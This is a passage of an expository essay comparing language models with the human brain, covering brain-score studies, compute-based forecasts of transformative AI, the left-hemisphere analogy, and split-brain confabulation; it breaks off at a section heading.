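The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, a co-author of the podcast study, reviewed an earlier version of the reanalysis in *Open reviews* (2025). He called it "unequivocally correct" about the methodological mistakes but worried that readers would dismiss the whole field. He checked a list of other studies, including those by Caucheteux and King and by his own collaborators, and found that they had kept neighbouring data together. The published reanalysis supports his finding. It reviewed 28 studies that used other datasets, and only one had shuffled its data.

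Nastase also thinks Schrimpf's datasets are too small and strange to settle the matter, because people read isolated sentences or short passages instead of following a long story. Larger datasets often do show the link between word prediction and brain score. He suspects the choice of voxels also mattered. Schrimpf's team used regions that respond more to sentences than to nonsense words. If such regions are uniformly active during every sentence, a language model has little variation to predict.

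This answers the criticism about shuffling well for the other studies, but simple features could still explain part of their results. Caucheteux and King kept blocks of five sentences together, and their untrained networks still averaged 0.019 on fMRI, about 40% of the 0.048 reached by a middle layer of a trained network. The rest does seem to depend on training. Even in the reanalysis, models that use context predicted brain activity better than fixed word vectors did.

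*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) used a much stricter test. Among other things, a model had to beat the best of several controls, such as random numbers and scrambled versions of its own activity, and reproduce the pattern of similarities between brain recordings. None of the 146 final comparisons passed. Jia also ran part of the test on real brain recordings in place of a model. They passed in one dataset, which compared repeated recordings, but failed all nine checks in a podcast dataset, which compared different people. A model's failure on the podcast data is therefore weak evidence that it works differently from a brain, because one listener's brain did not count as similar to another's either.

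### A 2026 study of creative thinking

In most of this research, people read or listen. Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking*, used fMRI recordings of 170 people thinking up original uses for everyday objects. In a control task, people named typical properties of the objects. The team gave the same instructions to about 20 open models with 270 million to 72 billion weights.

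They had too few objects per person to fit a linear map, so they used representational similarity analysis. For every pair of objects, they calculated the difference between the two brain patterns and the difference between the two model vectors, and checked whether both sets of differences ranked the pairs in a similar order. In the default mode network, a set of brain regions involved in creative thought, larger models matched the brain better (*r* = 0.55), as did models that scored higher on the creative task (*r* = 0.52).

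The method avoids the leak from shuffling because it has no training rows and each object goes into the model separately. The position of a sentence in a passage cannot affect the results either. But the results depend on the choice of vector here too. The correlation with size comes from the last token's vector and the correlation with creativity from the average of all the vectors, and each is weaker when the other vector is used. Both also weaken once the models have written an answer. The team used the best layer of each model, which inflates scores, but the correlation with size remained when they checked for this.

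The control task, in which people listed ordinary properties of objects, raises a larger doubt. Neither a model's size nor its creative performance significantly predicted the match in this task, which Ismayilzada and colleagues see as a sign that the effect is specific to creativity. Yet in most of their analyses, the match was about as strong when people listed properties as when they invented uses for objects. Much of the match may simply reflect which object people were thinking about, since any sensible representation would distinguish a kite from a brick.

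### What a high score says about mechanism

A linear map between two systems shows that they contain related information, which is expected when both respond to the same text. Similarly, two students' notes on the same lecture would predict each other well, even if one student wrote by hand in the room and the other typed from a recording.

Fitting can also hide differences. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgments about images. It then generated artificial judgments from each model and tested whether the same fitting procedure would identify the model that had produced them. In some cases a different model fit best, even though the right one was among the candidates. When researchers fit language models to brain activity, they don't expect any of the candidates to be the system that produced the data.

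Vision researchers know roughly in what order the brain's visual areas process an image, so they can check whether a network's layers follow the same order. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) points out that researchers don't understand the stages of language processing in the brain well enough to run the same check on language models. Researchers also have no agreed standard for telling a shared mechanism from a superficial correlation.

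Changing a model on purpose gives stronger evidence than correlation. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to predict brain activity badly but still predict text well. These models did worse on language tests, especially of meaning and grammar, and the paper concluded that a model needs to match the brain to be good at language. The result suggests that brain scores can reflect more than position and word counts. But recordings of people reading contain information about meaning and grammar, so training a model to lose whatever predicts the recordings would probably make it worse at both, even if the brain and the model use that information very differently.

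*Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling et al., 2026), a study of vision, distinguishes a model that is useful for predicting the brain from one that computes as the brain does. A language model that scores high on properly separated data can be a good tool for prediction. If it also predicts brain activity clearly better than position, word rate and fixed word vectors do, one can say that it represents some of the same information about words in context as the brain does. The score alone does not show that the model arrives at that information by the same steps or learned it the way a child does. It also does not justify predicting that the model will share the brain's other abilities or its weaknesses.

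## Forecasts from counting synapses and brain operations

Brain scores concern what brains and models represent. A cruder comparison looks only at how much computing each does. The human brain shows that a certain amount of computing is enough for human intelligence, so some people expect engineers to build a machine as capable as a person at about the time they can afford that amount. These forecasters can estimate the date because the price of computing has long fallen at a fairly steady rate.

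In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by about 2010. He estimated from the workings of the retina that a brain performs 10 trillion operations a second, and he expected supercomputers to be that fast by then. They reached that speed in 2008, according to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), but human-level AI did not arrive at that point. Later forecasters still compared computers with the brain, but they based the comparison on different quantities.

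### How many operations a brain performs

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, went through the evidence for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and consulted more than 30 experts. He counted floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one piece of arithmetic, such as adding two numbers. His main method counts the spikes that reach synapses, since each one nudges the next cell's voltage up or down:

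operations per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike

If the brain has 100 trillion synapses, each synapse receives one spike a second, and each spike counts as one operation, then the brain performs 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, operations a second. All three numbers are uncertain, and their uncertainties multiply.

| Assumption | Low | High | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
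| Synapses in the brain | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10 times |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 times |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 | 100 times |
| Operations per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | 10,000 times |

Older estimates often assumed about 100 spikes a second, which would raise the top of the range another hundredfold. Carlsmith thinks this is too high because spikes use energy. According to a 2003 calculation, an average of 1.8 spikes per neuron per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. The last factor, the number of operations per spike, can be one if a synapse simply changes the next cell's voltage by a fixed amount. A published estimate of 40 accounts for the effect building up and fading over about 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith's figure of 100 allows for things he may have missed.

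The estimate can change much more depending on which processes it includes. A simulation that updates every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike arrives, needs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second. Some researchers have trained artificial networks to imitate single neurons. These networks take 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ operations a second per cell, or 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ for 100 billion cells. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a whole brain would take from 10¹⁵ operations a second for a coarse model to 10⁴³ for one that follows single molecules.

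Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, and he put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at less than 10%. A physical limit gives some support to the higher figure. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which, given the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is enough for at most about 2 × 10²² erasures a second.

Carlsmith was estimating how much computing power would be enough to match a brain, which may be more than the minimum needed. He compares this to studying an old bridge, which may show that 100,000 bricks are enough to build another, but not how few a better design would need. His estimate also assumes the computer has the right software. In 2020, a chip costing about $10,000 could perform 10¹⁴ operations a second, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could perform 4 × 10¹⁷. By Carlsmith's figures, then, hardware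 powerful enough to match a brain already existed, but nobody had the software to do it.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Developers now get such programs by training networks, and training takes far more computing than running the finished model. In a 2020 draft report, Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore asked when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In the 2021 AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she described that change as the world economy growing ten times as fast.

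Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes her method. She first estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. She had no direct way to know this, so she took six quantities from biology, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be the right guide.

| Anchor | What it counts | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
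| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on examples of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | The same as short horizon, with examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same again, with examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
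| None | All the anchors are far too low | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 10²⁴ operations in 32 years, which is about a billion seconds. Cotra set the median much higher, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A low figure would also have implied that AlphaStar, a game-playing system of the time, had a good chance of being transformative.

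Most of the weight lies on the three horizon anchors. They assume a network about ten times the size of a brain, in case artificial networks are less efficient, as Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI*. The calculation is:

training operations = operations per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

The "horizon" is the length of an example, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the weights improved the model. A wrong guess at the next word is apparent immediately, while a bad research plan may take months to fail. Yudkowsky quotes figures of 10¹⁶ operations per second of experience and 10¹³ examples. Training would then take 10²⁹ operations if each example lasts one second, and 10³⁵ if each lasts a million seconds, or about 12 days. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in her forecast. Measuring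 the brain cannot reduce that uncertainty, because the horizon depends on how people train the network.

Cotra then projected when developers could afford the computing. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years and that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Combined with the anchors, these assumptions gave a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

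In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward to 2040, with probabilities of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. AI had progressed faster than she expected, and she had come to think that training on short examples might be enough. She had also reduced the abilities she thought transformative AI would need, since a model that could automate most AI research might transform the world without being able to do every other job.

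### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, thinks such estimates barely constrain when it will arrive. In his view, the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. The brain is a single data point about how much evolution needed, and engineers don't work the way evolution does.

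He illustrates this with electricity. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everyone knows that chips and brains use energy very differently. He argues that they also use computation very differently, and that people take comparisons of computation seriously only because they know less about this difference.

The parallel is clever but not quite fair. Developers have repeatedly improved models by training them with more computation, whereas using more electricity for the same computation would not improve them. Computation is therefore a much better basis for comparison than watts by Hesse's standard, under which the shared feature should help to produce the further one. An artificial network might still need far more computation than a brain, or far less.

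Yudkowsky also cites the writer Charles Platt's half-serious law that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report put it at 2050, which was thirty years away. The match is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't identify an error in her method, and some old thirty-year forecasts have held up fairly well. In 1993, for example, the novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

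Defenders, including Karnofsky, reply that the anchors are better for setting an upper limit on the date than for pinpointing it. If training a brain-sized network by brute force would work, then AI should arrive by the time someone can afford to do it, and any cheaper method would only bring the date forward. Yudkowsky answered that brute force might not work. He suspected that the design behind GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained in the same way, would stop improving at about the level one might expect of GPT-4. He did concede that it was awkward to call Cotra's date too late while denying that it was an upper limit. He therefore clarified that he thought the anchors provided very little evidence about the date, and that he expected AI sooner for other reasons.

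His guess about GPT seems broadly wrong, since language models have become far more capable than GPT-4. But developers also changed the training, mainly by adding reinforcement learning on long written reasoning, so nobody has run exactly the experiment he described.

### Treating weights as synapses

The comparison is usually simpler in public discussion. In the blog post *A Silicon Person* (geohot, 2020), the programmer George Hotz describes a neuron as a device that adds and a synapse as one that multiplies: "Each synapse is both a FLOP and a weight." By this count, a network with 100 trillion weights is the size of a human brain.

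That number became part of a false rumour about GPT-4. In 2021 Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, told Wired that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, which he said he had learned from talking to OpenAI. By the beginning of 2023 people were sharing a picture of a small dot for GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, beside a huge circle for GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, flatly denied the rumour in an interview that January, two months before GPT-4's release. OpenAI has not published the real number, but outside estimates are mostly below 2 trillion. The rumour probably appealed to people because the figure matched the brain's synapse count, which made a bigger model sound like an artificial person.

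Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop backpropagation, used the same count to argue nearly the opposite. He told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that a brain has 100 trillion connections and the largest language models have at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that the models may have a better learning algorithm than people do.

He is right that a network can hold a great deal of knowledge in relatively few weights. His conclusion about learning is less well supported. GPT-4 may know more because it trained on far more text than anybody could read in a lifetime. People also need many of their connections for seeing, moving and other things unrelated to storing facts.

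A comment on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* offers an explanation for the difference in size. An animal can't double its experience without living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, so evolution favored large brains that learn from little data. A company can collect more text fairly cheaply and train a smaller network on it for longer. If so, a model might match a person with far fewer connections, and brain size would be a poor guide to model size. Another commenter objected that a larger network learns faster from the same data, and that fast learning is what matters most in human intelligence. Both could be right, because a smaller network might match what people know without learning as quickly as they do.

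Newer designs have also separated the two things that Hotz equated. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a trillion weights but uses about 32 billion of them for each token. Anyone who compares it with a brain must choose between those numbers, which differ by a factor of about thirty.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Cotra expected better algorithms to contribute much less than they did. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, her figures implied that "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by how efficiently developers use it, would grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, because developers used 3.6 times as much computing each year and used it 3.0 times as efficiently. Cotra was close on spending and prices, but she assumed that efficiency would improve only about 1.3-fold a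 year. She relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, and warned readers that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ operations, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴, more than eleven powers of ten higher. At 3.6-fold growth a year, developers would reach the anchor in about 21 years, in 2041. (Cotra's own dates were later because she expected growth to slow down.) At 10.7-fold, they would reach it in about 11 years, in 2031. When the analyst John Crox put measured growth rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model, the estimate was 2030.

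Leading companies seldom publish the size of their models or training runs, so current figures are estimates. If computing has kept growing 3.6-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest training runs of 2026 use around 2 × 10²⁶ operations. With better algorithms, those runs would match roughly 10²⁹ operations using the methods of 2020, which is more than the lifetime anchor and about a thousandth of the short-horizon one. World economic growth has not sped up anywhere near tenfold, so the lifetime figure was probably too low for transformative AI as Cotra defined it. The unadjusted figure of 10²⁴ operations, for one brain running for 32 years, failed sooner, since Google's PaLM passed it in 2022 without that effect.

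Comparing models with the brain by size was a worse guide to their abilities than comparing them by computing. Kimi K2 has about a hundredth as many weights as a brain has synapses. Yudkowsky quotes 300 trillion weights for the brain-sized network in Cotra's report, 300 times as many as Kimi K2 has, and no developer has announced a model near that size. Models still became capable with fewer weights than a brain has synapses. According to Astral Codex Ten, by early 2026 they could already do most tasks that take a person seconds and were becoming able to do more of those that take hours. They have since proved famous mathematical conjectures.

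Cotra deserves credit for predicting that computing would drive progress and that developers would spend enormous sums on it. The brain comparison deserves less of that credit. Her anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ operations, a range so wide that the forecast date depends mostly on the growth rates. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the result, and says this may have been good luck. The evidence that more computing makes models more capable comes from training models and does not depend on synapse counts.

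More recent forecasts rely on tests of the models themselves. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new measurements of the length of tasks models can complete, where length is the time a human expert takes. Cotra now works at METR, the organisation that makes these measurements. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her predictions that January about software engineering already looked much too cautious.

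Nobody can yet say whether transformative AI will come near 2030, near 2050 or much later, or which horizon was the right one. It is also unclear whether some new method will make the calculation irrelevant, as Yudkowsky expected. Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second may stay unsettled even longer. A machine that could do everything a person can at that rate would confirm that it is enough, but a machine that needed a thousand times more would not refute the figure, because its designers might have chosen a wasteful method.

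## The comparison with the left hemisphere

Forecasts based on synapse counts treat the brain as a single amount of computing, but another popular comparison likens AI to only the left hemisphere. Its best-known advocate is Iain McGilchrist, a psychiatrist who has written two books about the brain's hemispheres. In *Resist the Machine Apocalypse*, published in First Things, he suggests that AI could be seen as "replicating the functions of the left hemisphere at frightening speed". He believes that the left hemisphere works with symbols that stand for experience, while the right is in touch with experience itself, including the body, deep emotions and context. A language model, which learns mostly from text and has no body, seems to fit his description of the left hemisphere well.

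McGilchrist argues that both hemispheres take part in everything but pay attention in different ways. He rejects the popular idea that the left is logical and the right creative. A bird picking a seed out of gravel has to focus narrowly on the seed while keeping a broad lookout for predators, and he thinks animals evolved two separate half-brains so that they could do both at once. In people, he says, the left hemisphere's narrow attention is good for grasping and controlling things, and the right hemisphere's broad attention is good for understanding the whole situation.

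In *Boyle Lecture 2026*, a lecture on God and truth, McGilchrist (2026) also compares AI to the left hemisphere because he thinks both are closed systems that cannot see their own limits. He says the left hemisphere calculates faster and more accurately than the right, but takes metaphors literally and is worse at grasping what a remark means as a whole. He also argues that better simulation brings a machine no closer to the real thing, just as making a line longer brings it no closer to being infinite.

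In *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (2023), the doctors Smith, Greaves and Panch apply the comparison to medicine. They write that when the right hemisphere is damaged, the left one dominates, and patients may become literal-minded, overrate themselves and state falsehoods without realising it. Language models also state falsehoods confidently, so the doctors compare a model to an unchecked left hemisphere, and a person who reviews its answers to the right hemisphere. However, they take their description of the hemispheres from one of McGilchrist's books, so the article does not independently support his view of the brain.

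They also expect engineers to eventually build counterparts to much of what the right hemisphere does. Brosnahan, a doctoral student in bioethics who draws on McGilchrist, disagrees. In *ChatGPT-5 and the Limits of Machine Intelligence*, he writes that the right hemisphere's contributions "cannot be modelled" and will therefore remain uniquely human.

### What research on the hemispheres supports

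The left hemisphere is dominant for language in about 90% of healthy people. *Knowing left from right* (Raemaekers, Schellekens and colleagues, 2018) reports that other functions, including face perception and spatial attention, also rely more on one hemisphere. After a stroke in the right hemisphere, some people stop noticing things on their left, a condition called neglect. But the two hemispheres are almost mirror images in much of their handling of sensation and movement. *Interhemispheric co-alteration of brain homotopic regions* cites a finding that the brain's patterns of connected activity at rest are more than 95% symmetric.

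There is little evidence that some people are "left-brained" and others "right-brained". In *An Evaluation of the Left-Brain vs. Right-Brain Hypothesis*, Nielsen, Zielinski and colleagues (2013) examined brain scans of 1,011 people aged 7 to 29. They compared how strongly pairs of regions were connected in one hemisphere with the same pairs in the other. They found nine hubs, including the classic language areas, with many connections that were stronger on the left, and eleven hubs, mostly involved in attention, with many that were stronger on the right. In a left-brained person, the connections among the left hubs should all lean left more than usual. But a strong lean in one connection went with a strong lean in another only if the two shared a hub.

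This is good evidence against the personality types of popular psychology, but it does not refute McGilchrist, whose theory is about two kinds of attention in every normal brain.

The better evidence for his view comes from people with damage to the right hemisphere. Many of them speak fluently but have trouble with pragmatics, the use of language in context. In *Exploring Pragmatic Deficits in Relation to Theory of Mind and Executive Functions*, Tsolakopoulos, Kasselimis and colleagues (2023) tested 25 Greek speakers who had survived a right-hemisphere stroke and 37 healthy people. In one example, Maria walks into an office, sees that the window is closed and says "It's hot in here!" Participants had to decide whether she was describing the temperature or wanted someone to open the window. They also explained metaphors such as "The mother is an angel". The patients did worse on both tests.

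Patients differ a great deal, though. Tsolakopoulos and colleagues cite an estimate that 50–80% of people with right-hemisphere damage have communication problems, and only some of those have trouble with pragmatics. Researchers also disagree about which abilities suffer. *Neuropragmatics*, a 2026 review by Gutiérrez Cisneros, Foucart and Brunellière, reports that these patients understand indirect requests but struggle with metaphor, irony, humour and picking out the relevant information in a conversation. Familiarity may explain part of the disagreement, since *Clinical Focus on Prosodic, Discursive and Pragmatic Treatment* describes difficulties with unconventional requests and new metaphors in particular.

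These problems do not point clearly to the right hemisphere either. People with schizophrenia also have trouble with metaphor, and people with traumatic brain injuries have trouble with irony. A pilot study, *Pragmatic Communication Deficit and Functional Outcome*, found no substantial overall difference between patients with left and right brain damage. The two groups differed on only one subtest, about interpreting what speakers intend, and the patients with right-hemisphere damage did better on it. The researchers thought this was probably because some of the patients with left-hemisphere damage had aphasia, a loss of language ability. A language model that takes everything literally would therefore resemble several kinds of patient.

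### Objections to McGilchrist

Talk of left and right brains has a bad reputation, partly because the brain is so complex that almost any general statement about it has counterexamples. Prospect's *Iain McGilchrist and the battle over the left-brain, right-brain theory* (2022), a favourable review, concedes this but considers McGilchrist's version much more sophisticated. McGilchrist argues that scientists asked what each hemisphere does, found that both do everything, and wrongly concluded that there was no important difference. He thinks they should have asked how each one pays attention. He also points to about 25 delusional syndromes, all but one of which are more common after damage to the right hemisphere.

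This is a fair reply to anyone who confuses his theory with popular psychology, but it makes the theory harder to test. If both hemispheres take part in everything, few abilities can show whether a machine has the equivalent of only one. He also uses the contrast to explain the fall of ancient Greece and Rome, modern bureaucracy and schizophrenia, and an idea that fits so many things is hard to prove wrong.

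Comparing AI to the left hemisphere has a more direct problem. McGilchrist says AI lacks a body and any contact with experience, but a human left hemisphere has both. It controls the right hand, and Prospect quotes him as saying that each hemisphere can sustain consciousness on its own. A model's lack of a body may matter a great deal, but it is a difference from the left hemisphere, so it belongs to what Hesse called the negative analogy.

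### Giving models the patients' tests

The claim about abilities can still be tested. If models lack what the right hemisphere contributes to language, they should have trouble with indirect requests, jokes, new metaphors and the gist of a story. Earlier models partly fit this prediction. *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (2025) summarises research from 2023 in which models were weak on humour and irony and more likely than people to choose literal meanings. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that advanced models like GPT-4 often matched or beat people at pragmatic reasoning but were still limited at working out what a speaker implies.

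Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave eight newer models 1,886 multiple-choice questions, half in English and half in Mandarin. On the English questions, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash got 97% of the indirect requests right, 98% of the metaphors, all of the joke endings, and 92% of the questions about whether two sentences made a coherent story. Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model from Meta, got 88% of the indirect requests right but only 45% of the metaphors and 23% of the joke endings, where guessing would give 20%.

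The researchers wrote harder questions from dialogue in two television comedies, *The Big Bang Theory* and the Chinese series *My Own Swordsman*. The questions covered jokes, irony and hints, such as answering "Did you like what I played?" with "Playing Vivaldi is complicated". Ten native speakers of each language answered the same questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Jokes | Irony | Hints |
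|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | | | |
| Native speakers | 66.0 | 85.0 | 79.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78.3 | 95.0 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.7 | 85.0 | 65.0 |
| Average of all eight models | 41.7 | 54.4 | 52.7 |
| **Mandarin** | | | |
| Native speakers | 66.5 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 85.0 | 95.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.3 | 78.3 | 88.3 |
| Average of all eight models | 42.3 | 52.3 | 49.0 |

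Gemini beat the native speakers on five of the six sets and was one point behind on the other. Most of the other models did worse than people. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct joke endings on the easier English questions rose with model size, from 45% to 57% to 73%. This improvement didn't require adding anything like a right hemisphere, so the small models' failures are poor evidence that language models in general lack one.

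The kinds of mistakes the models make give McGilchrist some support. On the easier English questions, 79% of their errors came from choosing the literal meaning. On the Mandarin irony questions from television, the literal meaning accounted for 76% of the models' errors but only 15% of the native speakers'. The models may choose the literal answer simply because it often shares words with the remark. When the researchers prompted models to think about the speaker's intentions, a smaller share of the errors were literal, but the models often chose a different wrong answer instead.

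Gemini's scores are limited evidence too. The comparison group had only ten people, and the television scripts may have been in the models' training data, although Cao and colleagues changed the characters' names and shortened the scenes. For jokes, the answer counted as correct was the writers' original punchline, so a person could lose a point for preferring a different one. The researchers also turned off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, which may have lowered some of their scores. Choosing the right explanation of a joke is easier than following a long conversation or being funny. None of these questions tested whether a model could give the gist of a long story, and the metaphor score combined new and familiar metaphors.

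Even so, the best result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model must be as literal-minded as an isolated left hemisphere. It does not show that the model understands jokes the way people do. According to *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), it is still unclear whether models represent figurative language as people do, even when the models' judgments match people's.

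### Why brain scores lean to the left

Some brain research does connect language models with the left hemisphere. Early studies of brain scores, which measure how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity, found nearly the same scores in both hemispheres. This was odd because language depends strongly on the left. *fMRI predictors based on language models of increasing complexity* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, 2024) investigated this by comparing how well 28 models, with 124 million to 14.2 billion weights, predicted the averaged brain scans of 49 English speakers who had listened to *The Little Prince*.

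The smallest model, a version of GPT-2, predicted both hemispheres about equally well, while the largest, Qwen1.5-14B, predicted the left better. Across all 28 models, the gap between left and right grew with the logarithm of the model's size (*r* = 0.89). The researchers always tested on a separate stretch of about ten minutes, which avoided the leak from shuffled data that had inflated some earlier brain scores.

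In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) then looked for what a model learns that produces the gap between the hemispheres. They used ten copies of one model, OLMo-2 7B, saved at different points in its training. The gap appeared abruptly after about 10 billion tokens. At around the same point, the model began to give "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" a higher probability than "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" and to write well-formed sentences.

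These are signs of formal competence, which means knowing the rules and patterns of a language. The gap did not follow the model's ability to match brackets, which it learned earlier, or its scores on arithmetic, science questions and common-sense reasoning. The pair found the same link with grammar in two other models, and in recordings of French and Chinese speakers. But the model may have learned other things at the same time as grammar, so the timing alone cannot prove that grammar caused the gap. The researchers also warn against concluding that brain scores depend only on syntax, since an earlier study found that changing a sentence's meaning affected the scores more than changing its word order.

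"Left" and "right" here refer to the brains of the people in the scanner. The researchers used the same numbers from the model to predict activity in both hemispheres, then compared the two scores. A higher score for the left hemisphere does not make the model a left hemisphere. Larger models also predicted the right hemisphere better than smaller ones did, though the improvement was smaller than for the left. The most likely explanation is that learning grammar gives a model information that matters more to activity on the left.

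### What tests cannot settle

McGilchrist would probably not change his mind if a model got every joke right, because if simulation never gets any closer to understanding, a perfect score is just a better simulation. According to Ralston College's *AI and the Battle for the Soul with Iain McGilchrist* (2026), he also holds that intelligence is necessarily embodied. On that definition, a model without a body cannot be intelligent, whatever its test results. Brosnahan's statement that the right hemisphere's contributions "cannot be modelled" is ambiguous. The results above count against him if he means abilities such as understanding irony, but not if he means felt experience, which a multiple-choice test cannot measure.

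Much of McGilchrist's argument is about what people should value. He thinks AI mainly offers power and control, when people need wisdom, and that decisions about human beings call for virtue and lived experience as well as calculation, but he sees good uses for AI, such as reducing pollution. Someone could accept or reject these views regardless of what they think of his neuroscience.

The practical advice can be tested without settling anything about hemispheres. A hospital could check whether human oversight works as Smith and colleagues hope by having doctors review a model's answers and counting the errors they catch. In *Totalitarian Technics*, Brosnahan (2025) argues that AI scribes, programs that record and summarise medical appointments, favour what is easy to measure over intuition and the relationship with the patient. But he accepts that much depends on whether doctors spend the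 time they save with their patients or use it to see more patients. A hospital could measure that too, although it would still have to decide how much a longer conversation is worth if another patient has to wait.

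## Split-brain patients and models' explanations of themselves

Research on the left hemisphere has also led to a narrower comparison with language models than McGilchrist's. After surgeons disconnect the two hemispheres, some patients confidently give reasons for actions that the speaking half of their brain did not start. Language models also give fluent reasons for their answers, and researchers have found ways to check those reasons against the computation that produced the answers.

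### The chicken claw and the snow scene

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the hemispheres. In the 1960s Michael Gazzaniga worked out how to show these "split-brain" patients something that only one hemisphere would see. Each hemisphere receives what lies on the opposite side of the point a person is looking at, so Gazzaniga flashed pictures on one side for about a quarter of a second, too briefly for the patient to look towards them. LeDoux, Michel and Lau (2020), in *A little history goes a long way*, report that patients could name things on the right but not on the left, because most people depend on the left hemisphere for speech. They could still identify things on the left by pointing with the left hand, which the right hemisphere mainly controls.

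In 1978, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described an experiment in which a split-brain patient saw two pictures at once. His left hemisphere received a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snow scene. He then had to point to cards that went with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken, which matched the claw, and his left hand chose a shovel, which matched the snow. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* (Marinsek, Turner and colleagues, 2014) reports that when the experimenter asked him why, he replied that the claw went with the chicken "and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". His left hemisphere, which produced the speech, had information about the shovel he had chosen, but not about the snow.

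Patients gave similarly wrong explanations when they acted on written commands. A patient known as P.S. could read with both hemispheres but speak only with the left. When the researchers flashed "stand up" to his right hemisphere, he stood and explained that he had needed to stretch. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016) describe another test in *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism*. A patient's right hemisphere received the word "smile" and his left the word "face", and he drew a smiling face. When asked why, he answered, "What do you want, a sad face?"

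Gazzaniga thought a left-hemisphere process produced these answers, and he called it the "interpreter". On his theory, it looks for causes, and when the body does something the interpreter did not start, it makes up a reason from whatever information it has. LeDoux and colleagues recall that the researchers drew on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find it stressful when events do not match their expectations and try to remove the mismatch. Gazzaniga also proposed that everyone has an interpreter, which helps them feel that they are a single person in control of their actions.

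Split-brain patients cannot provide good evidence for that last proposal because there are few of them, they have a history of epilepsy, and striking quotations do not show how often a patient admitted to not knowing. Experiments on healthy people help more. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes one from 2005 in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the faces, and many people failed to notice and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. But a 2021 study found that such reports also draw on real internal evidence about the decision, and that misleading feedback has more influence when this evidence is weak. People's explanations of themselves therefore seem to be partly memory and partly guesswork.

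### How divided the patients are

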